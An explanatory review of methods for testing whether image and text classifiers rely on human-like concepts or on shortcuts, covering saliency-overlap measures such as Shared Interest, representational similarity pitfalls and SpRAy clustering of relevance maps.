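# Measuring how closely AI models' behaviour matches human concepts, and finding the patterns that recur

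## What it means for a model to match a human concept

Researchers in machine learning, psychology and neuroscience test whether an AI model shares a human concept by comparing the model's behaviour with categories that people have defined, such as regions marked in a photograph or the branches of a taxonomy. Some want to predict how a model will behave on untested inputs, while others use models as theories of human perception. In both cases the result is usually a score, which is hard to interpret because a model can do well against a human category without having anything like the human concept.

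Two image classifiers could both name the animal in a photograph correctly 95 times out of 100, even if one responds to the animal's shape and the other to the background. The second does well because nearly every cow in the collection stands on grass. Despite their equal accuracy, only the shape-based classifier comes close to matching the human concept of a cow. The difference would show up in their accuracy on photographs of cows on a beach.

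In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tested a commercial image-labelling service on photographs of cows, including cows on beaches. The service labelled a cow in an Alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but its top five labels for one beach picture included water and seashore, and not cow. The researchers then measured the effect with camera traps, which are motion-triggered cameras fixed in one place, so the background hardly changes from picture to picture. A classifier trained on pictures from ten cameras got 19.06% of new pictures from those cameras wrong, and 41.04% of pictures from nine others. The mix of species was similar at the old and new sites, so it probably does not explain the gap. It is less clear how much of the gap comes from the background itself. When the researchers cropped each picture to a box around the animal, the error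 rates fell to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate at new sites was still more than double the rate at old ones. Camera type and viewing angle also change from site to site, and could contribute to the gap.

Ordinary testing rarely exposes such a difference. Researchers usually split one collection at random into a training set and a test set, so a background that usually appears with cows in one also does in the other. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a toy example. The researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons always in the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, count the white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by location. All three give the right answer on test images with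 the same layout, so those images can't show which rule the network learned. When the researchers broke the link between location and category, the network did no better than guessing. It had learned the location rule, which fit all of its training data.

### Same answers, different procedures

A model's behaviour is the outputs it gives for a set of inputs. A concept is a shared human way of sorting things, together with the features that make something belong. A strategy is the procedure a system uses to reach its answers. A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the data but isn't part of the human concept, such as grass in photos of cows.

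Two systems can behave identically while using different strategies. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) illustrates this with two sorting algorithms. Quicksort picks one element of a list, puts the smaller elements on one side of it and the larger on the other, and repeats this on each side. Mergesort cuts the list in half, sorts each half and merges the results. Given the same list, both always return the same output, but by different procedures. A program that shuffles the list at random will usually return something else, which is enough to show that it does not sort. Similar behaviour is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a similar strategy.

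The right photograph can tell the two cow classifiers apart, but quicksort and mergesort return the same output for every list, so an observer would have to time them or read their code to distinguish them. The "necessary" half of the claim also needs qualifying, at least for people. Someone who looks at the same blurred picture twice may give two different answers, so some mismatch is compatible with a shared strategy.

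Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues argue against the tacit assumption that human-like performance implies a human-like strategy. They give the example of rats that learned to find their way through a maze, apparently by subtle differences in the colour of the walls, although rats' retinas are poorly equipped for colour. The rats were actually smelling the paint. The story came from a personal communication, so it is more an illustration than evidence. They advise against crediting a model with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain the result just as well, adapting a rule that the psychologist Lloyd Morgan laid down for animal behaviour in 1903. This seems the right place to put the burden of proof, but the rule does not show that any particular model uses a shortcut.

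### Outputs, input features and internal representations

Outputs may not settle whether a model matches a human concept, so researchers also compare systems at other levels. Comparing outputs only requires querying the model, but comparing the input features behind an output requires a saliency method, which scores how much each part of the input mattered to the output. Many of these methods calculate how much the output would change if a given pixel changed slightly. A researcher can then compare the resulting map with the region that people marked, or with another model's map. The maps for the shape classifier and the grass classifier would differ even where their answers agree. But a map doesn't show which property of the highlighted pixels mattered. For example, standard image networks tend to label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant, and a map that covered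 the whole cat could still match the region a person would mark.

Internal representations are the activations, the numbers that a network computes at some layer on the way to its answer. Two networks may have different numbers of units, which makes their activations awkward to compare directly. A common solution is to give both networks the same stimuli, make a table for each network showing how similar its activations are for every pair of stimuli, and compare the two tables. People can also judge how similar two things are, so their judgments can be put in the same kind of table.

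A network's internal representations and its outputs constrain each other only loosely, as *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) explains, so representations alone can't settle whether a model matches a human concept. If two networks give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification step accounts for the whole difference. But networks with similar outputs may still have dissimilar representations.

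Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, give a simple example with four artificial neurons that respond to directions on a circle. The neurons' preferred directions are 90 degrees apart, and each neuron's response falls to zero a quarter-turn from its preference. The stimuli are four directions, also 90 degrees apart. If the preferences line up with the stimuli, each stimulus activates exactly one neuron and the similarity between neighbouring stimuli is 0. Rotating all four preferences by an angle $\varphi$ changes that similarity to $\sin\varphi\cos\varphi$, which reaches 0.5 at 45 degrees. A simple linear readout, rotated to match, still recovers every direction perfectly, so the similarities have changed even though the responses have lost no information about the stimuli.

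Similarity measures can also make two networks look less alike than they are. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) compares small networks that computed whether a sum was odd or even with others that computed only simple linear features. Two networks that both did the odd-or-even task looked less similar to each other than either did to a network that did only the simple task. Similarity tables can mostly reflect the features that take up the most room in a representation, whatever else the network computes.

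Models whose internal representations are closer to people's also don't reliably perform better or behave more like people. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) reviews a finding that models with representations either very close to people's or very far from them learned new tasks from few examples better than models in between. It also reports that more accurate object-recognition models often fit human judgements worse.

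### The human reference

Nobody can measure a human concept directly. As Muttenthaler and colleagues note, cognitive scientists mostly treat people as black boxes too, and infer what is inside from behaviour. Every comparison therefore uses a human reference, which is data that stand in for the concept.

Researchers can compare a model with human concepts as recorded in annotations, such as the boxes that three to ten paid online workers per image drew around the animals in camera-trap pictures. They can also use taxonomies, such as the dictionary-like network WordNet or the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. Other sources are recorded human answers, including the wrong ones, and judgements of similarity, for which researchers may ask a person to pick the odd one out of three objects. Definitions can also be used once somebody has turned them into keystones, which are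 sets of questions that only a person who has understood the concept answers correctly.

All of these leave something out. A botanical taxonomy classes the tomato as a fruit and most cooks do not, so a model that groups it with onions would score lower against the taxonomy and higher against the cooks' categories. Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Abstraction Alignment*, a method for comparing models with taxonomies, that both sides of their comparison are proxies. The taxonomy stands in for human concepts, though it may not match any individual's exactly, and the model's outputs stand in for its internal representations. A low score can therefore mean that the reference was poor. It can also be desirable, for example in medicine, where one might want a model to do better than the people it learned from.

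Even with a good reference, a raw agreement figure means little unless we know how much agreement to expect by chance. Suppose a person and a model each answer 95% of the questions correctly, and their mistakes are independent. We would expect both to be right on about 90% of the questions and both to be wrong on 0.25%, so their records of right and wrong would match on 90.5% of the questions. If each were right only 60% of the time, the expected match would be 52%. An observed match of 90% would therefore be strong evidence of similarity for the less accurate pair, but no evidence for the more accurate one. Chance-corrected agreement accounts for this difference. For right and wrong answers, the chance-corrected measure is error consistency, written κ, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement.

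People do not reach perfect consistency (κ = 1) with one another, so comparing a model's κ with the human–human value is fairer and more informative than comparing it with 1. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann used data from ten volunteers who had sorted pictures into 16 categories, where each picture combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. κ averaged .331 between two people and .068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard image network. The network therefore reached about a fifth of the consistency that people have with each other. A model could also exceed the human–human value, since one that reproduced the average of many people's answers could agree with each person better than people agree among themselves.

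### Searching for patterns that recur

A score averages over a whole test set, but a specific mistake that recurs is often a more useful finding. A recurring pattern is a kind of success or failure that researchers find in many instances, or in many models, using one stated definition. Without that definition, the count depends on how generously the person counting interprets each case.

A top-down search starts with categories defined in advance. The tool that Boggust and colleagues built lets a user describe a pattern in the terms of a taxonomy (for example, the model divides its confidence among several species, all of them trees) and then retrieves every image that fits. Because the categories are already named, counts are easy to compare across models. But the search returns only what someone thought to ask for, and some patterns are hard to anticipate. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues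 describe a pneumonia detector that had learned to identify the hospital an X-ray came from, for example by a metal token in the scan, and could then base its predictions on how common pneumonia was there.

In a bottom-up search, an algorithm first sorts instances into clusters by some measure of similarity, which might compare the images, the saliency maps or the wording of the answers. A person then looks through the clusters and names them. This can reveal something nobody suspected, like the metal token. But the clusters depend on the similarity measure and on how many clusters the researcher allows, and people asked to name a cluster will generally find a name even if its members have nothing meaningful in common.

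### Four explanations of a high score

A model can score highly against a human reference for any of four reasons, and more than one may apply to the same result.

The model may share the concept. A network that told stars from moons by shape would, like people, still tell them apart if someone moved or resized the figures. Only tests with such changes can support this explanation, because a network that relied on location would get the same score on the original test images.

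A model may also use features that differ from the human ones but happen to occur with them in the data. The language model BERT performed above chance at picking the correct line of argument in a set of short debates. People do this by following the argument, but BERT relied on cue words such as "not", and its performance dropped to chance when researchers removed such cues from the data.

A high score can also be an artefact of the measure. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) tested centered kernel alignment (CKA), a popular way of comparing two similarity tables on a scale where 1 means a perfect match. They compared a pair of scrambled networks, made by adding random noise to every parameter of a trained ResNet, with a related pair, the trained ResNet and a version of it trained further on the small photographs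 of the CIFAR-10 collection. In the first layer, on 20 of those photographs, the scrambled pair scored 0.99 and the related pair 0.95. This happens because photographs with similar pixels produce similar activations in the early layers of almost any network, so both tables get their structure from the photographs. After Cui and colleagues subtracted the part of each table that pixel similarity predicts, the scrambled pair scored 0.43 and the related pair 0.72. From the fifth of the network's eight blocks of layers onwards, however, even the corrected measure could hardly distinguish related networks from random ones.

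Finally, the score may come from peculiarities of the test items. Klabunde and colleagues warn that two models can look alike because the inputs were easy, and the same is true of a model and a person. In the data of Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, people and image networks are both about 96% accurate on ordinary colour photographs, so their answers nearly always coincide. On black silhouettes of objects, people average 75% and the networks 54%. Correcting for chance agreement does not solve the problem for the photographs, because with 4% errors on 160 pictures each side makes about six mistakes, too few to show whether they fall on the same pictures.

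## Comparing what a model relies on with what people mark as relevant

Researchers who check saliency maps by eye look at one picture at a time, and usually at only a few. *Shared Interest* (Boggust, Hoover and colleagues, 2022) instead calculates how much the features that mattered to a model overlap with the features that a person marked as relevant, and then sorts the model's answers into eight recurring patterns. This works only if the saliency map shows what the model used and the annotation shows what a person would have used, and there are reasons to doubt both.

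### From a saliency map to a set of features

The simplest saliency method, vanilla gradients, scores each pixel by how much a slight change to it would alter the model's output for one class. Calculating these scores requires access to the network's internals. LIME, another common method, only requires querying the model. It divides a photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, then repeatedly hides a random selection of patches and records the model's output for the class. It then fits a linear model that predicts the output from which patches were visible. A patch with a large positive weight raised the output for that class.

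Both methods produce continuous scores, so someone has to choose a cut-off to decide which pixels belong to the set S used in the comparison. For vanilla gradients, Boggust and colleagues kept the pixels that scored more than one standard deviation above the image's mean. For LIME, they kept the five patches with the largest positive weights. For text, they used Integrated Gradients, a method related to vanilla gradients, and added words in order of importance until the model reached its original prediction with 85% confidence.

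The other set, G, comes from people. For photographs, it was every pixel inside the box that annotators had drawn around the labelled object in ImageNet, a large collection that researchers use to train and test image classifiers. For pictures of skin lesions, it was the outline of the lesion. For text, it was the sentences in beer reviews that people had marked as being about one aspect of the beer, such as its aroma. The model had to predict the reviewer's score for that aspect.

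### Three measures of overlap

Boggust and colleagues compute three scores from the two sets, each between 0 and 1. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of shared features by the number that appear in at least one set. Ground truth coverage (GTC) is the proportion of the human-marked features that mattered to the model, and saliency coverage (SC) is the proportion of the features that mattered to the model that people had marked:

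$$IoU = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G \cup S|} \qquad GTC = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|G|} \qquad SC = \frac{|G \cap S|}{|S|}$$

Suppose a box contains 100 pixels, the model's salient set contains 50, and the two share 40. The union then has 110 pixels, so IoU is 40/110, or about 0.36. GTC is 40/100 = 0.40 and SC is 40/50 = 0.80. Most of the pixels the model relied on are inside the box, but they cover less than half of it.

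The three scores contain only two independent pieces of information. Whenever the sets overlap at all,

$$\frac{1}{IoU} = \frac{1}{GTC} + \frac{1}{SC} - 1,$$

so anyone who knows the two coverage scores can work out the IoU. In the example, 2.5 + 1.25 − 1 = 2.75, and 1/2.75 is 0.36 again.

None of the scores corrects for chance. If S were a random set of pixels, SC would on average equal the share of the photograph that lies inside the box. With a box of 100 pixels in a photograph of 1,000, a random S would average 0.10, so the model's 0.80 would be far above chance. If the same box filled most of a photograph of 125 pixels, a random S would also average 0.80.

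The cut-off also has a large effect on the scores. If an analyst keeps only the 20 highest-scoring pixels from the same saliency map, and all of them are in the box, SC rises to 1.00, while GTC and IoU fall to 0.20. If the analyst keeps 200 pixels, of which 90 are in the box, SC is 0.45, GTC is 0.90 and IoU is 0.43. The first result looks like a model that relies on a small part of the object, and the second like one that relies on the whole object plus a lot of background, although only the cut-off has changed.

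Boggust and colleagues describe their method as robust to the choice of cut-off, but they also advise against comparing scores across different saliency methods or different ways of choosing S. Both can be true if "robust" means that all eight patterns still appear somewhere in the data, but not if it means that each photograph keeps its pattern. They also warn that a cut-off that fixes the size of S will lower GTC and IoU for large objects. Their rule for LIME seems open to a similar problem, since five patches may not cover a truck that fills the frame.

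### Eight recurring patterns

Boggust and colleagues found the patterns by sorting and reading through instances from several models and datasets, refining the definitions as they added more instances. Each definition combines the overlap scores with whether the model's answer was correct. The photographs below come from ImageNet, the model is ResNet-50, and the saliency method is LIME.

| Pattern | Answer | Overlap | Example |
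|---|---|---|---|
| Human aligned | Right | High IoU | Almost every pixel in the box mattered to the answer "trailer truck" |
| Sufficient subset | Right | High SC, low GTC | The model recognised a tractor mostly by its tyre |
| Sufficient context | Right | Low IoU | The model answered "snowmobile" because of a helmet |
| Context dependent | Right | High GTC, low SC | Both the streetcar and the tracks mattered to the answer "streetcar" |
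| Confuser | Wrong | High IoU | The label was "moped" and the model answered "motor scooter" |
| Insufficient subset | Wrong | High SC, low GTC | The label was "shopping cart" and the model answered "whippet", because of two dogs in the cart |
| Distractor | Wrong | Low IoU | The label was "moped" and the model answered "church", because of a church in the background |
| Context confusion | Wrong | High GTC, low SC | A field beside a trailer truck led to the answer "harvester" |

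The same patterns appeared in the beer reviews, where a prediction counted as right if it was within 0.05 of the reviewer's score on a scale from 0 to 1. In a distractor case, the reviewer had praised a "sweet malty" smell, but the model relied on "metal", "corn" and "nothing awesome" from elsewhere in the review and predicted a low aroma score. This looks like a shortcut, since people who like a beer's taste tend to like its smell too, and a model can therefore predict the aroma score fairly well from remarks about something else.

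Several of the wrong answers are due more to the labels than to the model. Many people would struggle to tell a moped from a motor scooter, and there really is a church in the other photograph. Boggust and colleagues cite both as examples of known flaws in ImageNet, whose labels can be ambiguous and name only one object in a photograph that may contain several. Sorting by pattern groups such cases, so it is useful for cleaning data even if the saliency maps are only roughly right.

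### Where the definitions overlap

As defined, the patterns overlap. The union of G and S is at least as large as either set, so IoU can never exceed GTC or SC. If "low" means the same thing for every score, a low GTC or SC therefore implies a low IoU. Every "sufficient subset" or "context dependent" answer then also meets the definition of "sufficient context", which is a right answer with low IoU. Among the wrong answers, every "insufficient subset" or "context confusion" is also a "distractor".

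Separate cut-offs for each score could reduce the overlap. Boggust and colleagues don't give numbers for "high" and "low", and recommend choosing them from the distribution of scores. In a diagram in *Shared Interest*, the salient set covers half of the marked region and nothing outside it, so SC is 1.0 while GTC and IoU are both 0.5. If GTC counted as low up to 0.5 and IoU only below 0.1, this example would count only as a sufficient subset. But IoU equals GTC whenever S lies entirely inside G. If the salient set were a tyre filling a twentieth of the box around a tractor, both scores would be 0.05, and the photograph would still fit both patterns.

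A better fix is to require both coverage scores to be low for "sufficient context" and "distractor". Boggust and colleagues may have intended something like this, because one of their case studies describes the sufficient-context reviews as those where the salient words and the annotation don't overlap at all. With this change, three yes-or-no questions determine the eight patterns: whether GTC is high, whether SC is high and whether the answer is right. "Human aligned" and "confuser" would need both coverage scores to be high, which guarantees a fairly high IoU (at least 0.67 if both are at least 0.8).

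Anyone who used the published definition of "sufficient context" to count how often a model relies on the background would also count answers for which the model relied only on the object.

### Two people try the method

Boggust and colleagues tested the method with a dermatologist and a machine-learning researcher. For the dermatologist, they trained a ResNet-50 to classify photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign, and it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.822. They then spent 30 minutes looking at examples of each pattern with him.

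He began to trust the model when he saw that it had classified some malignant lesions correctly from the lesion itself. He was also interested in the context-dependent cases, where the surrounding skin mattered as well, because cancerous cells can extend beyond the visible edge of a lesion. He wondered whether the model was picking up changes that doctors miss. But in many of the sufficient-context and distractor cases, the model relied on skin far from the lesion or on artefacts in the photograph. He could tolerate a few of these, but there were so many that he concluded, "I would discard the model."

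That was probably the right decision. The artefacts appeared only in benign images in this dataset, so a model that used them as a sign of a benign lesion could miss a cancer in a clinic where they appear in malignant images too. In MIT News' *Does this artificial intelligence think like a human?*, Boggust emphasises that the dermatologist reached a confident decision in about half an hour. There was no comparison session with randomly chosen images, so we don't know whether the dermatologist would have reached the same decision without the patterns, or how long it would have taken. The session also relied on LIME being right about the artefacts. One could check this more directly by pasting an artefact into photographs of malignant lesions and seeing whether the model's predictions changed.

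The second session lasted 45 minutes. The participant was one of the developers of Sufficient Input Subsets (SIS), a saliency method that looks for a minimal set of words sufficient for the model's prediction. The researcher had previously analysed the same beer reviews by skimming a large unsorted file. Most reviews had high SC, which the researcher took as a sign that SIS was capturing meaningful words. The patterns also revealed reviews in which the word "beautiful" was enough for a correct prediction about the beer's appearance, although it could just as well describe something else. Among the sufficient-context cases, the researcher found incomplete or incorrect annotations, none of which they had noticed in the earlier analysis.

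This is slightly better evidence than the first session, because the researcher could compare the method with an earlier attempt at the same task. Anyone can also confirm an annotation error by reading the review, whether or not the saliency method was accurate. But the researcher had helped develop the saliency method and had already seen the reviews. A study of one person can show that a method is usable and can reveal a particular problem, but showing that it leads to better decisions would require more participants and a comparison group.

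Boggust and colleagues also ran the comparison in reverse. A user marks a region of a photograph, and the tool calculates a saliency map for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. It then returns the classes whose maps fit the region best. When they marked the face and body of an otterhound, the top three classes were all dog breeds, though none was otterhound. They got dog breeds again when they marked only the snout. This suggests that the network associates even small features, such as a black nose, with dogs in general.

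### Do saliency maps show what the model used?

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, gives the best-known reason for doubt. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random ones, layer by layer, and checked whether the saliency maps changed. A map that stays much the same can't be showing what the network learned. Vanilla gradients and Grad-CAM, which builds its map from the network's last convolutional layer, passed this test, but Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, failed.

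Boggust and colleagues reply that faithfulness is a separate issue, since even a perfectly faithful method explains only one instance at a time and would leave analysts with thousands of maps to read. That is a good argument for aggregating the maps, but the pattern names are claims about the model, so calling an answer "human aligned" is a mistake if the map is wrong. Boggust accepts this in MIT News, cautioning that the technique is only as good as the saliency methods it uses.

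They also report that all eight patterns appear with every saliency method they tried. One of those methods was Guided Backpropagation, whose maps hardly depend on what the network has learned. Since even this method produces all eight patterns, their appearance with every method is weaker support than it seems.

The best evidence for saliency maps comes from models with a known shortcut. *Explanation Alignment*, a 2024 follow-up by Bang, Boggust and Satyanarayan, added a small coloured square to the corner of pictures of handwritten digits. One network was trained with colours that matched the digit, and another with random colours. On test pictures with matching colours, the two were 99.6% and 98.1% accurate. With random colours, the first network's accuracy dropped to 46.1%, so it had clearly been relying on the square. The difference also showed up in vanilla gradients, a saliency method,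 without the random-colour test. For the first network, the most salient pixel was in the coloured square in 93.7% of pictures and in the digit in only 4.8%, compared with 69.9% in the digit for the second network.

So saliency maps can reveal a shortcut, at least when it is visible and separate from the object. The second network had nothing useful to rely on except the digit, yet its average IoU with the digit was only 0.294. With this method, an IoU of 0.3 may indicate full reliance on the object, so reading it as 30% agreement with people would be a mistake.

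The scores also depend heavily on the saliency method. Bang and colleagues tested 195 ImageNet classifiers and found average IoUs between 0 and 0.2 with vanilla gradients. With Grad-CAM, which they could apply to 150 of the models, the range was 0.1 to 0.6. They recommend comparing models only under the same saliency method. Even then, the comparison may not be fair. Transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, scored lower than convolutional networks. Bang and colleagues suggest this is partly because vanilla gradients tend to produce rectangular blocks on transformers.

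Changing the saliency method can reverse the ranking of models, as Morrison, Mehra and Perer (2023) found in *Shared Interest...Sometimes* with two transformers and two convolutional networks. They compared saliency maps for 100 ImageNet photographs with masks that combined several people's judgements of which regions mattered. The transformer Swin-T had the lowest average IoU (0.079) with XRAI, a method that scores whole regions of an image, but the highest (0.264) with Grad-CAM. The convolutional network EfficientNet-B6 fell from first place with XRAI (0.221) to third with Grad-CAM (0.189). Morrison and colleagues say that convolutional networks align better with people under XRAI and transformers under Grad-CAM, but their averages don't support the claim about Grad-CAM. The other transformer, CaiT, scored only 0.101 with that method, so the two convolutional networks were still slightly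 ahead on average.

Swin-T can hardly be both the most and the least human-like of the four, so at least one of the two rankings must reflect the saliency method more than the networks. Bang and colleagues argue that averaging over many pictures compensates for occasional mistakes in the maps. Averaging should work for random errors, but it won't remove consistent ones, such as blocks that a method always draws for one kind of network.

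### Is an annotation a record of human reasoning?

Even a perfectly faithful saliency map would need a good human reference. An ImageNet box shows where an object is, not how the people who drew the box recognised it. Most people could recognise a tractor from a tyre and part of the cab, so a model that relied on those parts might be closer to human reasoning than one that used every pixel in the box. Yet the model that used the whole box would count as human aligned, while the one that used only the tyre and part of the cab would count as a sufficient subset.

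Boxes also include things that aren't part of the object. In the shopping-cart example, the model relied on the dogs' faces and not on the cart. The case still counted as high SC, presumably because the dogs were inside the box around the cart. The table therefore lists it as a case where the model relied on too little of the right object, although it relied on a different object.

Boggust and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They note that a sufficient subset may mean that the annotation includes irrelevant material, and their method accepts any kind of annotation, so the boxes can be replaced with something better. Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021) found that a baseline built from human attention was more effective for evaluating saliency maps than an outline of the object. In skin-disease classification, Singh, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Agreement Between Saliency Maps and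 Human-Labeled Regions of Interest*, had three people mark the relevant region in each image and used the majority's choice. Having several annotators also lets researchers calculate how well they agree with one another. Without that measure of human agreement, it is difficult to tell whether an IoU of 0.264 is poor or close to what a second person would get.

Many tasks have more than one reasonable reference annotation. Bang and colleagues trained three copies of a network to detect smiles in photographs of faces, and all three were 92% or 93% accurate. The most salient pixel was in the mouth for 84% of the photographs in the first copy. In the second, it was in the mouth for only 0.2% and in the nose for 54%, and the third copy used both. The second copy looks badly misaligned if the annotation covers only the mouth, but all three score above 99% if it covers the skin of the face. People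 can recognise a smile from the cheeks and eyes as well as the mouth, so neither annotation is obviously right, and Bang and colleagues acknowledge that defining a human explanation is subjective.

Choosing a human reference is harder for vision-language models, which take both images and text, because a box around one object doesn't show which words go with which part of the picture. Harshit and Tasdizen (2024) address this with human visual attention data aligned with text, which could be used as the reference for a phrase-by-phrase comparison.

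A better annotation would still only show where people look. Even a perfect IoU doesn't show which property of the pixels mattered, although Boggust told MIT News that at one end of the scale "your model made the decision for the exact same reason a human did". Bang and colleagues give the example of a model that uses only the apple's pixels but recognises the apple purely by its red colour.

Bang and colleagues found no correlation between their ImageNet models' overlap with the human boxes and the models' accuracy on a new task, although one might expect higher overlap to help if it meant that a model had learned human concepts. They gave the models one example of each class in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. They suggest that these pictures may be too simple for overlap to matter, since most contain a single object and little background that could mislead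 a model.

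## Grouping explanations to find shortcuts

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. About a fifth of its horse pictures have a copyright tag at the bottom, usually on the left, because they came from the same horse-themed website. According to *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019), nobody seems to have noticed the tags for almost a decade. Researchers noticed them when they looked at what two classifiers were relying on.

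One was a deep network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the edges and textures in each region of a picture and feeds the summaries to a linear classifier. On horses, the two had similar average precision, a score out of 100 for ranking the horse pictures above the rest. The deep network scored 81.60 and the Fisher vector classifier 80.45. Averaged over all 20 classes, the gap was much wider, at 72.12 to 59.99.

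Lapuschkin and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, a saliency method that scores each input pixel so that the scores add up to the model's output. The highest-scoring pixels were on the horse and rider for the deep network, and on the tag for the Fisher vector classifier. The "Clever Hans" of the title was a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions.

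The designs of the two systems probably explain much of the difference. The Fisher vector classifier computes eight summaries of each picture, one for the whole and the others for strips and quadrants, so it can easily pick up a tag that always sits in the same corner. The deep network had already been trained on many ImageNet pictures of zebras and sorrel horses, so the tag was less useful to it.

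Comparing the maps with boxes around the horses, as Boggust and colleagues did for ImageNet, would have shown that the older classifier relied on something outside the box. But this method would have put a tag, a hurdle and a patch of grass in the same category, "sufficient context". Finding that one particular feature recurs requires comparing the maps with each other.

### From relevance maps to clusters

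Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) automates most of that comparison. It starts with a relevance map for every picture of one class. It then shrinks each map to a 20 × 20 grid by adding up the relevance in each cell, so every picture gives 400 numbers, whatever its original size. Grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50 gave qualitatively similar results.

The next step is a similarity graph. Each picture gets a link to the *k* pictures whose maps are closest to its own, where *k* is the logarithm of the number of pictures (about 7 for a class of 1,000, taking the natural logarithm). Let $w_{ij}$ be 1 if pictures *i* and *j* have a link and 0 otherwise. The number of links that picture *i* has is $d_i = \sum_j w_{ij}$, and a matrix called the graph Laplacian is

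$$L = D - W,$$

where *W* contains the $w_{ij}$ and *D* has the $d_i$ on its diagonal. This matrix is useful because, for any list of numbers *v* with one number per picture,

$$v^\top L v = \sum_{\text{links } ij} (v_i - v_j)^2 .$$

If the pictures fall into two groups with no links between them, we can give every picture in one group a 1 and every picture in the other a 0, and the sum is zero. Each completely separate group adds one eigenvalue of zero to *L*.

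Suppose there are six pictures in two groups of three, and each picture is linked only to the other two in its group. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. If we add a single link between the groups, they become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. Only one is now exactly zero, but the big jump after the second (the eigengap) still indicates two clusters. Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of the matrix so that they could compare classes with different numbers of pictures.

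A standard clustering algorithm then uses the eigenvectors to assign each picture to a cluster, and a person looks through the pictures and maps in each one. For the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures, the gaps suggested several clusters, and the researchers identified four strategies. One relied on the horse and rider, and another on hurdles and other show-jumping equipment. The last two relied on the tag, one in portrait pictures and the other in landscape pictures.

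Neither the raw photographs nor the deep network's maps separated in this way. The clusters therefore reflect something about how this classifier used the pictures, which sorting the pictures by appearance would probably have missed. Ranking the 20 classes by how readily their maps split also put "horse" first for the Fisher vector classifier and "boat" second. For boats, the classifier relied on the water, and it classified a picture of a shipwreck on land as "aeroplane".

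The two tag clusters show that the number of clusters can differ from the number of strategies. Most people would call "look for the tag" one strategy, but the algorithm splits it in two because it compares *where* the relevance falls, and resizing every map to the same square puts the tag in a different place for portrait pictures than for landscape ones. SpRAy does the clustering "without any human interaction", as Lapuschkin and colleagues write of its whole summary of the classifier's strategies, but a person had to name the clusters and see that both were about the same tag.

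### Testing a suspected shortcut by editing the input

A cluster shows that relevance falls in similar places in many pictures, but the classifier might classify them the same way without the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues tested this by editing the pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier classified it as a horse.

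*Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a review, calls this kind of test counterfactual, meaning that it changes one or a few factors, holds everything else constant, and checks whether the output changes. Removing the tag showed that the classifier needed it to recognise that horse, and adding it to a picture with no horse showed that the tag could produce the answer by itself. The deep network serves as a control, since its steady output suggests that removing the tag hadn't damaged the picture in some other way.

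These edits were made to example pictures, so they don't measure how many of the classifier's answers depended on the tag. Across the whole dataset, the researchers compared the proportion of horses that each model found in pictures with and without a tag. The Fisher vector classifier found a considerably higher proportion in the tagged pictures, while the deep network's results differed little. This comparison is weaker evidence about causes than the edits are, because pictures from the same website may resemble each other in other ways.

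Such a comparison can mislead. The deep network also did better on pictures with hurdles, although its relevance maps highlighted the horses and the riders' knees. These pictures tend to show a horse from the front in mid-jump, and this view may simply be easy to recognise. Editing out the hurdles and leaving the horses would be a more direct test.

SpRAy's detection of the horse tag is also less impressive because the researchers had already found the tag by reading individual maps. A better example is a shortcut in the deep network that they had missed when inspecting maps for all 20 classes by hand. The network accepts only square pictures, so they had padded each photograph by repeating the pixels at its edge. For a plane in flight, this usually adds plain blue bands. SpRAy found a small cluster of aeroplane pictures in which the relevance was on the top and bottom borders.

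They then tried five alternatives to the usual padding on all the aeroplane test pictures, and each lowered the average score for "aeroplane". Random noise lowered it most, but this proves little by itself, since noise could disturb almost any output. Sky-blue bands lowered it least, as one would expect if the network responded to plain sky at the border.

The same bands raised the aeroplane score of pictures that contained no aeroplane. The effect was larger for about 3,800 landscape pictures, padded at the top and bottom, than for about 900 portrait pictures, padded at the sides. This is much better evidence than a few edited horse pictures, because it covers the whole test set and the effect appears in both directions. However, these are changes in score, and the network still relied mainly on the aeroplanes themselves to recognise them.

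### Shortcuts that clustering misses

SpRAy compares maps cell by cell, so it works best when a shortcut appears in the same place in each image. In *Ensuring medical AI safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) tested this with a ResNet-50 trained to detect melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. They had added a black circle, like the edge of a microscope's view, to some of the melanoma pictures. Clustering the relevance maps revealed the circle, but pictures with a ruler next to the lesion were scattered across the plot, presumably because the ruler can lie anywhere.

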